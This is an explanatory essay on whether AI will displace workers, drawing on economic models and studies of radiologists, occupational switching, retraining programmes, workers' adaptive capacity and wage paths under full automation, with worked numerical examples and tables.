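Radiology is the best-known case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. Radiologists are still in short supply, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

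According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists has risen by 17 per cent since 2016, and their average pay has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. Radiologists and the technicians who operate the scanners are both in short supply. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 technicians.

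Radiologists read scans, but they also compare them with the patient's history, judge how urgent the case is, tell other doctors and sign the report. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and two co-authors argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are similar bundles of tasks that a worker has to do together. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* presents this as a supply-side answer, alongside Imas's argument about demand. Even if customers buy no more, a firm may be unable to separate the automated task from the rest of the job and dismiss the person who did it.

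The radiologists' experience shows that a job need not shrink once AI can do its central task. It doesn't show that AI created the extra demand for radiologists, since an ageing population needs more scans anyway and new radiologists take years to train. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* quotes an economist who limits the reassurance to a future in which AI does not become AGI.

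The evidence from other occupations is less reassuring. SIEPR found growth in postings for software developers, but this does not show whether beginners are getting the work. Bank tellers kept their jobs when cash machines first arrived, but their numbers then fell sharply over two decades as business moved away from branches. Freund and Mann note that many weavers stayed on in the mills after the power loom arrived, fixing faults and minding several looms. But Autor and Thompson cite the handloom weavers in small workshops, whom the factories put out of business quickly after 1815.

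### Jobs with few tasks, and gaps that close

Imas's argument is less reassuring for jobs with only one or two main tasks. About three million Americans drive trucks. They look fairly safe on exposure scores based on language models, but a long-haul driver's work is mostly driving, and other people often load the truck and plan the route. Once a machine can drive safely, little of the job is left. Imas therefore worries more about truckers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, whose work combines research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients.

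Firms have the most reason to automate the last task that keeps a worker employed. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has nineteen other tasks, the firm still needs the worker afterwards, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage.

A reader commenting on Imas's essay points out that workers in jobs with many tasks could become steadily more valuable as AI takes over one task after another, then lose their jobs almost overnight when it can do the last few. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves gradually.

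The order of tasks matters as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can do in a row. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because handing the work to them and back would cost more than the lost quality. Being better than AI at a step therefore protects a worker less when the step is in the middle of an automated sequence than when it comes at the end, as meeting the client might.

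Some gaps in what machines can do last only a short time. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine briefly beat both people and machines working alone, until the machines improved so much that the human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. Wages can keep rising until late in such a process. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives an example in which wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of all tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

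In May, Amodei added a caveat of his own, that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and the strain could cause major disruption. Lichtenberg explains that customers need time to find new uses for a cheaper service, and employers need time to expand. Bank tellers had two decades to adjust to the cash machine. AI has been closing its gaps in office work within a few years, so an accountant could lose the last tenth of the job before the new clients arrive.

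## Can workers switch jobs when similar jobs are exposed too?

An accountant whose whole job is automated can still look for another job that uses the same skills. How much that helps depends on what the other job pays, and AI may have lowered that pay too. For example, a hypothetical worker could earn 100 as a paralegal, 95 analysing claims for an insurer or 80 in care work.

| What happens | Paralegal | Claims analysis | Care work | Best available pay | Loss |
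|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 95 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Paralegal pay falls 20% | 80 | 95 | 80 | 95 | 5 |
| Pay in both office jobs falls 20% | 80 | 76 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Pay in both office jobs falls 30% | 70 | 66.5 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If only paralegals' pay falls, the worker moves to claims analysis and gets back 15 of the 20. If pay falls by a fifth in both office jobs, the worker loses the full 20, because moving to claims analysis doesn't help and care work pays no more than the reduced paralegal wage. Care work helps only if pay falls further, by keeping the loss from growing. The third premise of the argument about AI's breadth, that AI also reaches the jobs displaced workers would move to, depends on how often pay falls in both jobs at once.

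### Why clustered shocks cut wages more

Fan, an economist at Yale, tests this with a model of 306 American occupations. In the model, workers' productivity varies by occupation, and each worker takes the job in which their productivity earns them the most. Productivity is correlated across occupations that use similar skills. A good data analyst would probably make a good financial analyst too, but might be a poor welder. Fan measures similarity by how heavily each occupation relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, using about 200 O\*NET ratings.

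When a machine takes over some of an occupation's tasks, employers need fewer people in it. If workers can leave easily, many do, those who remain become scarcer, and pay falls only a little. If they can't, pay has to fall further. The fraction of the shock that ends up in relative wages is:

share passed on to wages = σ ÷ (σ + λ)

σ measures how strongly demand for an occupation's workers responds to their wage. Fan uses a value of 1.34 from earlier research. λ measures how readily workers switch occupations in response to a particular pattern of wage changes. If nobody can switch, λ is zero and wages absorb the whole shock.

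The same workers can have a high λ for one shock and a low λ for another. Fan illustrates this with four occupations, two cognitive and two manual. If demand shifts from one cognitive job to the other, workers can follow it without changing the kind of skill they use. With Fan's estimates for cognitive work, λ is then 4.8, and 22 per cent of the shift passes into wages. If demand shifts from both cognitive jobs to both manual ones, the easiest job for cognitive workers to move to is also in decline, so λ drops to 1.1 and 55 per cent of the shift passes into wages.

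Those estimates come from the spread of industrial machines and conventional software between 1980 and 2000. Fan followed the same people in the same jobs to measure how much automation had cut their pay, then looked at how employment moved between occupations in response. A model that treats every move as equally easy, however similar the occupations, gives a single elasticity of 3.12. Fan's model gives 1.10 for moves between kinds of skill, 4.8 for moves within cognitive work, 4.4 within interpersonal work and 2.1 within manual work. About two-thirds of the switching happens between occupations that share a skill.

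Fan measured AI exposure by having ChatGPT judge whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help. ChatGPT judged that it could do about a third of them, and these tasks are heavily concentrated in certain occupations. Exposure is 86 per cent for economists and 71 per cent for electrical engineers, but 8 per cent for licensed practical nurses and 2 per cent for textile machine operators. Fan also broke the differences in exposure between occupations into patterns and ranked them by how easily workers could change jobs in response. The pattern that makes changing jobs hardest accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in exposure to AI, compared with 23 per cent for earlier automation.

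### How much pay switching recovers

Fan's main estimates apply to workers whose pay falls by 40 log points, or about a third, relative to other people's. Switching jobs recovers 20 per cent of that loss when earlier automation causes it and about 27 per cent when AI does. These averages cover everyone who began in the occupation, including those who stay. In the model that ignores similarity between jobs, switching recovers 30 per cent, so allowing for similarity cuts the recovery by a third for automation and by about a tenth for AI.

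These percentages translate into similar wages. A worker who earned 100 would earn 67 without any chance to switch jobs. Being able to switch raises that to an average of 73 after automation and 75 after AI, and to 76 in the model that ignores similarity. Most of the loss remains even without clustering, because most people are already in the job they do best and would be less productive elsewhere.

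Clustering also makes the original pay cut larger. Fan estimates that in production jobs heavily exposed to automation, up to 45 per cent of a fall in demand passes into wages, compared with 30 per cent in the model that ignores similarity. If demand fell by 30 per cent, pay in those jobs would fall by up to 13.5 per cent instead of 9. For the occupations most exposed to AI, about 35 per cent passes into wages, so the same fall in demand would lower pay by about 10.5 per cent. Fan's results support the third premise, but by these estimates clustering adds only modestly to the pay office workers lose to AI.

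Workers exposed to AI can switch jobs more easily than workers exposed to automation because cognitive skills transfer more widely than manual ones. Fan estimates transferability at 0.77 for cognitive skills and 0.48 for manual skills on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.18, so the true difference could be much smaller. A data analyst can move into management, which relies on similar cognitive skills and is less exposed to AI (28 per cent for chief executives), while a welder's skills are more tied to the trade. However, there are far fewer management posts than analysts who might want one.

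Fan did not observe AI's effect on wages and instead assumes that exposure to AI cuts pay by as much as the same degree of exposure to earlier automation did. The estimates are all relative to other workers and leave out the general rise in wages that higher productivity could bring. A worker who loses a third compared with others may therefore lose less than that in buying power, or even gain.

Workers in jobs that AI can barely do, such as roofing, would gain more from the same clustering. In these occupations, 40 to 45 per cent of the relative rise in demand turns into higher pay, because displaced analysts and other office workers can't easily come in and compete.

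Fan also studies the speed of adoption, using a version of the model in which changing occupations takes time. After 1985, automation spread gradually, and movement between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the change in demand. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, movement would absorb less than a third at first and about another third over the following decades. Switching would recover around one-third of the wage losses during the transition, compared with about half for automation. Both shares are higher than the 20 and 27 per cent above because workers in this version draw a new set of abilities every year, which makes changing jobs easier than it really is. The comparison between slow and fast adoption is therefore more useful than either figure alone.

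### Crowding in the next job

In the paralegal example, pay in claims analysis stayed steady as paralegals moved in. If the newcomers instead push it down by 8 per cent, to 87.4, a paralegal who switches loses 12.6 rather than 5. The existing claims analysts also lose 8 per cent of their pay, even though AI has not affected their work. Economists call this a ripple effect. It spreads the losses more thinly across the two jobs, since each paralegal who leaves eases the downward pressure on paralegal pay.

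Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, reduce the question to three elasticities. One, σ, is how readily employers replace workers with machines. (Fan uses the same letter for something else.) Another, ψ, is the demand elasticity for what the occupation produces. The last, κ, is how readily workers change occupation. In the simplest version of their model, when technology makes an occupation's output one per cent cheaper than other occupations' output, its relative wage falls by this percentage:

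(σ − ψ) ÷ (σ + κ − 1)

The relative wage rises if customers respond to lower prices (ψ) more strongly than employers replace workers (σ). For scientific technicians, whose work they consider the easiest for AI to replace, σ is 2.51 and ψ is 1.34. If everyone moved between routine and non-routine jobs as readily as young workers do, κ, which measures how easily workers switch jobs, would be 5.4 and the relative wage would fall by 0.17 per cent. At the estimate for older workers, 1.4, it would fall by 0.40 per cent. The estimate for young workers is imprecise, but the decline in mobility with age fits the history of telephone operators and factory workers.

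Carpena and Galle then simulate the spread of language models across nine broad occupations. Real wages rise in all nine, from 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians to 4.8 per cent for mechanics and transport workers. Technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 per cent. In this model workers respond mostly by changing occupations, so differences in pay stay small. When Carpena and Galle allow for unemployment and changes in working hours, people who did not finish high school gain the most, with a 9.3 per cent rise in real income.

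These gains depend on the size of the productivity shock. Carpena and Galle took the 25.1 per cent increase in speed that consultants got from GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment and scaled it to other occupations according to their exposure. Their model also groups jobs into nine occupations, which hides much of what Fan measures. A payroll clerk who becomes a file clerk stays within administrative services, so the model does not account for AI threatening both jobs.

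The way economists group occupations may also explain why they disagree about how mobile workers are. Carpena and Galle estimate an elasticity of 3.4 for moves between routine and non-routine work, about three times Fan's estimate of 1.10 for moves between kinds of skill. When Fan sorted occupations into separate groups instead of letting each one draw on several skills, the estimate rose to between 2.05 and 2.67.

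*AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) examines which workers can change occupations without losing the value of their skills. Koca used German employment records from 1998 to 2021 to sort workers into four types by what they earned in different occupations and how they moved between them. Two types are generalists, who do about equally well in many occupations. The other two, which make up 45 per cent of workers, are specialists. A translator who is good at little except translating loses most of that advantage by leaving, while a computer scientist who would also make a good engineer can move into engineering. In Koca's simulation, wages rise overall, but specialists fall behind generalists.

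In the simulation, the largest movement of workers is from manufacturing and construction into business, law and administration, the occupation group most exposed to AI. Koca assumes that AI does its share of tasks at no cost and that customers readily replace one occupation's output with another's. The price of office services therefore falls but doesn't collapse, and the workers who provide them produce more and earn more. This is the high-elasticity case from the arithmetic of the last tenth. In a parallel study of Denmark, Valerie Smeets, Lin Tian and Sharon Traiberman assumed that one sector's output is a poor substitute for another's, and found that lower-income workers end up worse off in absolute terms. Koca thinks this assumption probably explains much of the disagreement.

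### When AI makes the other job easier

Fan holds the barriers between occupations at the level estimated from late twentieth-century data, but AI could lower them. If AI helps a care worker read an insurance policy and draft a decision, that worker can compete for a claims analysis job they previously couldn't get.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) builds this possibility into a model estimated from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. In the model, workers have five kinds of skill and improve them by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability. AI can speed up a task, take it over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. The model includes simplification mainly because of experiments in which less skilled workers gained the most from AI.

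In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 per cent. Without simplification, that ratio would rise slightly. Total pay shrinks in office support and in business and financial work, and grows most in building maintenance and construction. Some occupations lose more than half their workers, yet nearly everyone is better off because people who leave find work elsewhere that now pays more.

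That conclusion depends on a model with no unemployment, in which a clerk who leaves one occupation starts the next without a gap. The main scenario also assumes that adopting AI is free. When Althoff and Reichardt add an adoption cost, calculated from how many workers used AI in 2024, the average gain falls from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the pay ratio still falls by 15 per cent. Because the average gain depends so heavily on one assumption, it is weak evidence that switching will leave workers better off. The narrowing of pay gaps looks more robust.

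The model is also least reliable for moves between detailed occupations, which matter most for AI's breadth. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 for 22 broad occupational groups but only 0.20 for detailed occupations. The model therefore gives some indication of whether office workers will go into health care, but much less of whether a paralegal will become a claims analyst.

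Simplifying a job has drawbacks for the people already in it. Someone who spent ten years learning to write contracts loses part of their advantage when AI lets a beginner write passable ones. In the model, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold their value better. Workers also learn less when their tasks require less skill, so average skill falls. The simplified job may be easier to enter but pay less than before, as happened to the inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied.

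### Job seekers in Flanders

All these results are simulations, but *Worker resilience to technology shocks* (Rademakers, 2024) presents evidence on real job searches, from research by Rademakers, Diego Dabed and Sabrina Genz. They studied 33,352 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, who became unemployed between March and September 2021. Claimants had to list the jobs they wanted and their experience in each. The researchers used a language model to compare the task descriptions of 1,435 jobs, then estimated whether openings in similar jobs helped people find work.

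Only the most similar jobs helped, mainly for people early in their careers. They did little for people from routine jobs, because the jobs most like theirs were also heavily exposed to automation. In a simulation, making it easier to get hired in similar jobs lowered exposed workers' chances of finding work, since it tied them more closely to other declining occupations. The simulation leaves out changes in wages and hiring that this might cause. Rademakers and co-authors warn that job-search software could do harm by steering people towards the vacancies most like their old job.

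This supports Fan's account of automation, with time out of work as the outcome instead of pay. The pattern does not hold for every technology. Openings in similar jobs did improve the chances of finding work for people exposed to recent software, and people more exposed to AI found jobs faster than others. But the measure of AI exposure came from patents, and the job searches began more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The AI results show that a technology can be aimed at a group of related jobs before it reduces hiring in them.

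### What the models leave out

The simulations assume that the set of tasks AI can do is fixed. Fan's scores describe which tasks generative AI could do when ChatGPT rated them, and Koca's scores use the same kind of rating. Althoff and Reichardt allow for slow, moderate and rapid progress, but the workers in each scenario adjust to a single, completed change. In reality, AI keeps gaining abilities. Suppose a paralegal earning 100 moves to claims analysis at 95, and two years later AI cuts pay there by a fifth, to 76. If the worker then moves to care work at 80, they lose the same 20 as if they had gone there directly, but they have changed jobs twice.

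This omission probably makes Fan's 27 per cent too high for the longer term. The estimate relies on workers finding cognitive jobs that AI does badly, and the MIT tests suggest that AI is improving at nearly all text-based work at a similar pace. Moving into management may therefore help workers less in 2030 than in 2026. Manual jobs are likely to remain an alternative for longer, but Fan's low elasticity for moves between kinds of skill means few office workers would do well in them.

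The models also mostly assume that employers adopt AI. Fan takes adoption as given, and Carpena and Galle apply their productivity gain to every exposed occupation at once. If employers are slow to buy AI or reorganise around it, as many have been, fewer workers will need to move in any one year, and retirement will account for more of the decline in exposed occupations. Only Carpena and Galle's extended model includes unemployment, and none of the models accounts for whether a worker has the savings or training to make the move.

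Leaving out new occupations biases the results the other way. Althoff and Reichardt say their method could include new tasks, but that it is hard to predict those tasks or the skills they would need. Census clerks kept adding job titles throughout the twentieth century, and a model limited to the occupations of 1980 could not have included a typesetter's move into web design.

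## Can exposed workers retrain and afford to move?

Few office workers would do well if they moved straight into manual or caring work, so most would need to retrain first. A bookkeeper who wants to become a nurse needs a place on a course, money to live on while studying, and a hospital with vacancies when the course ends.

### What training did for workers from exposed jobs

The main US law on job training, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, pays for courses for people who are poor or have lost their jobs. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.9 million periods of training under the act between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who sought public help but received only assistance with their job search. Training raised the quarterly earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $900 before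 2020 and about $2,900 in 2022–2024. People from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout the period.

Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and less to courses that taught skills useful alongside AI. Training can keep helping in this way only while less exposed jobs have room for newcomers.

The first version of the study, from August 2025, covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023 and gave one average for all years. Hyman and colleagues found that trainees from exposed jobs earned $1,470 a quarter more than their counterparts, or about 14 per cent. Those who trained for another highly exposed job gained only $1,039. Moving to less exposed work brought the largest gains, yet most trainees, from all kinds of job, ended up in work at least as exposed as the work they had left.

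The gains in the first version came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were finding it unusually hard to hire. Hyman and colleagues suggest that firms short of applicants consider people they would normally pass over, and that a certificate helps them choose. In the later version, less exposed workers gained in every period, which suggests that the hiring boom was not the whole explanation. It may still have mattered a great deal for exposed workers, whose gain before 2020 was less than a third of their later gain. An earlier review of more than 200 programmes found that, if anything, they work better when jobs are scarce, so the question is not settled. If AI displaced many people at once, they would be retraining in a weak job market, where Hyman and colleagues' first results imply smaller gains.

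The data also have gaps. In the first version, only 22 per cent of training periods had complete occupation records, and the matched sample fell to 108,215. Earnings records end three quarters after the course. Caseworkers help decide who trains, so selection is partly a matter of luck, but they may also favour people they expect to succeed. The trainees had earned around $40,000 a year, and the most common jobs among the most exposed were in customer service, checkout and office work. Karen Ni, a co-author of the study, warned in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) against applying the results to everyone.

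Some people trained for more exposed work and earned more. In the first version, this was the average result for 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, and legal workers, mostly paralegals, ranked highest. Those records end in 2023, and AI has since become much better at legal and office work, so these gains may not last.

### A small system with a weak record

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examines 23 million periods of participation in the federal workforce system from 2017 to 2023. People received retraining in only about 5 per cent of them, and lighter help, such as job-search assistance, in the rest. Where the records were good enough to compare, 45 per cent went back to their old industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

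Jacobs and Canedy scored each person from −1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involves less routine work. The median was 0.01, or practically no change. That understates the failures, because people who left the programme without a job have no score. The routine-work half of the score measures exposure to older software, so a cashier who became a translator would do well on it but end up more exposed to AI.

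These results are compatible with Hyman and colleagues' gains, since a course can help the few who take it while the system as a whole returns people to the kind of work they came from. Randomised trials are harder to reconcile with those gains. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a national trial from 1987 to 1992 in which training produced no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. In a later trial, one-to-one counselling raised earnings, but the training courses had not done so after 30 months. Such trials assign training at random, which removes differences between groups that matching can miss. They took place in other years and under earlier laws, so they don't refute the recent gains, but they are a good reason to doubt that $2,900 a quarter is typical.

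Apprenticeships, in which an employer hires the trainee from the start, had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data but made up just 2 per cent of training under the act in 2023–24. People who get apprenticeships probably differ from those who don't, and a firm takes on an apprentice only if it expects to need the worker.

Retraining also takes time. A separate US programme pays for long courses for people who lose their jobs to imports. Jacobs reports that its participants were less likely to be in work than similar people for the first couple of years, and that four years after losing their jobs they still earned slightly less. A more recent study of the programme found better results for wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. Wage insurance helps people who can't afford to stop working for a year, but like retraining, it depends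 on an employer having a vacancy.

### Whether the destinations have room

*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans will need to move from shrinking occupations into growing ones over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. About one in seven, or 1.6 million, could move with little or no retraining. Almost half would face what McKinsey calls an "unpaved" pathway, with large gaps in skills, lower pay or extra qualifications. The figures come from McKinsey's own model, which assumes that growth will create more jobs than automation removes.

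Moving 11 million people in ten years means moving 1.1 million a year. Jacobs and Canedy put the number of federal training vouchers at around 200,000 a year, costing $500 million, or $2,500 each. At that price, vouchers for all 11 million would cost $27.5 billion, a little more than the government spends every year on Pell Grants for students, so the courses are affordable. It would be harder to find enough good courses, replace the wages people give up while they study, and find employers who want that many newcomers.

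McKinsey expects most job growth to be in health care, construction and management. Around 60 per cent of growing employment could be in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs, while more than 70 per cent of declining employment could be in the worst-paid two-fifths. But about 85 per cent of the growing jobs require some credential, which a displaced clerk may not have.

Care work shows the difficulty of retraining. An office clerk can become a nursing assistant fairly quickly, but the pay is low. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of trainees go into such low-wage support jobs, with little prospect of promotion. They also call these jobs highly vulnerable to automation, although most exposure measures put hands-on care among the safest work. Registered nurses earn much more, but they must get a nursing qualification and pass a licensing exam. Colleges can add nursing places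 only as fast as they find teachers and hospitals willing to supervise students.

The skilled trades have a similar problem. An American electrician usually serves an apprenticeship of four or five years, and most states or cities then require a licence. The number of places depends on how many firms will take a beginner, and fewer will when building slows. The work also suits some displaced people better than others. A 58-year-old secretary is unlikely to start again on a building site, and very few women work in the construction trades.

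McKinsey counts both legal licences and qualifications that employers merely prefer as credentials, but a wave of displaced workers would affect the two differently. Employers can drop a degree requirement themselves, and tend to do so when they can't fill posts, but they have little reason to when hundreds of people apply for each vacancy. Only lawmakers can change a licensing rule. Licences keep out people who could learn the work, but by limiting the number of workers they also keep pay high enough to make training worthwhile. If states relaxed them, more clerks could enter these jobs, but the jobs would probably pay less.

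### Who could bear losing a job

A worker with savings can look for longer or study first. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could bear and manage losing their job, for 356 occupations that cover almost 96 per cent of the US workforce. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combine four ingredients:

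1. Savings, measured as the median worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debts. Homes, vehicles and businesses do not count.
2. Transferable skills, measured by how closely an occupation's skills and activities match those of every other occupation. Large and growing occupations count for more.
3. Local job density, the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation live.
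4. Age, measured as the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They convert each ingredient into standard deviations above or below the average, then rank occupations by the mean of the four. Suppose an occupation is 0.8 below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills and 0.1 below on density, and its share of older workers is 0.2 above average, which counts as −0.2. Its mean is −0.4. If a fifth of American workers are in occupations with a lower mean, the occupation scores 20 out of 100.

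| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

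Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Women make up 86 per cent of this group, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The first three occupations in the table account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Receptionists fall just outside the cut-off, and raising it from the 25th to the 30th percentile would add about 1.3 million people.

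An abstract of Manning and Aguirre's paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research website gives lower figures, with 23.9 million well-placed workers out of 34.7 million, and 3.3 million poorly placed ones. It covers 300 occupations and probably comes from a 2025 draft. The larger figures are from the full text dated 9 January 2026.

Exposed workers score well mainly because they have money and live in cities. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings help people get through unemployment, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that there is much less evidence that savings lead to better-paid work. In one study they cite, workers who received severance pay worth two months' earnings searched longer for work, but their new wages were hardly any higher.

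Professionals may also have more to lose. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced graduates lost 20 per cent of their pay, compared with 3 per cent for displaced workers who had not finished high school, though a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a response to an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) points to the losses that Kogan and colleagues found among older, better-paid incumbents. Manning and Aguirre count all four ingredients equally, but Papanikolaou would prefer to weight each by how much it reduces the harm of job loss. He also suggests a version that includes housing wealth, because many households save that way.

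### If many people lose their jobs together

The evidence behind the index comes mostly from plant closures and mass layoffs in particular places, where most other employers carried on as before. Manning and colleagues warn that the index may be most useful for isolated job losses like these. If AI hit a cluster of related occupations at once, they say, the number of available jobs could matter more than a worker's own characteristics.

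Three of the four ingredients would then be less reliable signs that a worker can adjust. The skills measure gives an occupation credit for resembling others even if AI can do those too, except where official growth projections already account for this. A financial analyst scores well partly because many other analytical jobs are similar, and Fan expects those jobs to lose pay at the same time. Savings let a worker wait for a better offer, which helps less if the better offers have gone. A dense city has many employers, but also many people with the same skills looking for the same jobs.

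The 6.1 million clerical workers would be badly placed in either case. Manning and Aguirre note that displaced clerks could also crowd into jobs that AI barely touches, such as child care. The index is more likely to overstate the prospects of the 26.5 million, because their advantages depend on other employers still wanting people like them. In San Jose, only 2.9 per cent of workers are in occupations that are both highly exposed and poorly placed, one of the lower shares in the country. But if software firms there cut jobs at the same time, thousands of engineers whom the index rates as well placed would be applying for the same vacancies.

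## What happens if AI can do every kind of work, including new work?

If AI reached every existing occupation, displaced workers would depend on jobs that don't exist yet. New occupations have employed many people since 1940 because machines usually could not do a new task when it first appeared.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh explain in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* why a more general machine might take new jobs as they appear. They divide work into elements much smaller than the tasks in O\*NET, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression. At that level, a new job only recombines old elements. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI models, appeared with generative AI, but people had long done everything it consists of: deciding what result to aim for, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could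 do every element could, in principle, do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

In practice, doing the elements of a task well is not enough to complete it. In Epoch AI's November tests, even the best models never completed a whole task to an employee's standard. A new occupation also provides few examples at first for training a model. People may therefore hold new jobs for a while even if AI eventually learns to do them. How long that takes matters as much as whether it happens.

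### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank the elements of work by complexity, which they measure by the computing power a machine needs for each one. Adding up a column of figures takes very little, while keeping a two-legged body upright on rough ground takes a great deal, though people find it easy. As computing improves, an automation frontier moves up the ranking. Machines or people can do the work below the frontier, but only people can do the work above it. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest.

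Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 equally important tasks, and machines that can do as much as another 400 workers. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of 6.7 workers, while each of the other 40 gets only 2.5. Labour is scarce, so a person earns more than a machine with the same output. When machines can do 80 tasks, every task gets the equivalent of five workers, and labour is no longer scarce. Beyond that point, the human-only tasks don't have enough useful work for everyone. Some people go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone earns the same as a machine with the same output.

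The table shows how this economy changes under Korinek and Suh's equations, with the elasticity of substitution between tasks set to 0.5, as in their simulations. Output per worker and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
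| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages peak when machines can do a little over half of the tasks. When machines can do 80 per cent, wages have fallen back to their starting level, even though the economy is five times as large and only people can do the remaining fifth. Automation raises wages at first because it frees people to work on the tasks that limit output, but later it crowds too many people into too few of those tasks.

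Investment in machines raises the wage. If the economy had twice as many machines when the frontier reached 80 per cent, the wage would be 2.8 instead of 1, because people would again be the scarce input. The outcome therefore depends on how fast machines are built relative to how fast automation advances.

If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, faster automation raises wage growth until automation takes over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but more slowly. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. These thresholds assume that the stock of machines can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run, which is much faster than it has grown in rich economies, so the real thresholds would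 probably be lower.

There may, however, be a limit to the work humans can do, perhaps set by the capacity of the brain. If so, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. In a simulation that reaches full automation after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In a five-year version, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

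Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually stop growing even when automation is slow. If AI speeds up research, everything becomes more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo, who developed the theory of displacement and reinstatement with Acemoglu, works out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) where pay would settle after such a transition. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power grows without limit.

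Suppose AI can provide an hour of tutoring, as good as a human tutor's, with $2 of computing. Families will not pay a tutor much more than $2 an hour, because they can buy the AI lesson instead. Tutors will not have to accept much less, because customers would compete to hire one who charged $1.50. If incomes rise tenfold, families may buy more lessons, but the tutor's wage will stay near $2 because AI can still supply each lesson for that price. A tutor who can also do work that would take AI $5 of computing an hour will do that instead. A person's pay therefore depends on the work they can do that would take AI the most computing.

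The same reasoning gives labour's share of national income:

labour's share = computing needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + the economy's computing power)

If it would take 100 units of computing to replace everyone and the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. Their share falls to a tenth with 900 units and to 1 per cent with 9,900, though nobody's pay falls. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^54 for the computing power the economy could eventually have. On those figures, labour's share would be close to zero.

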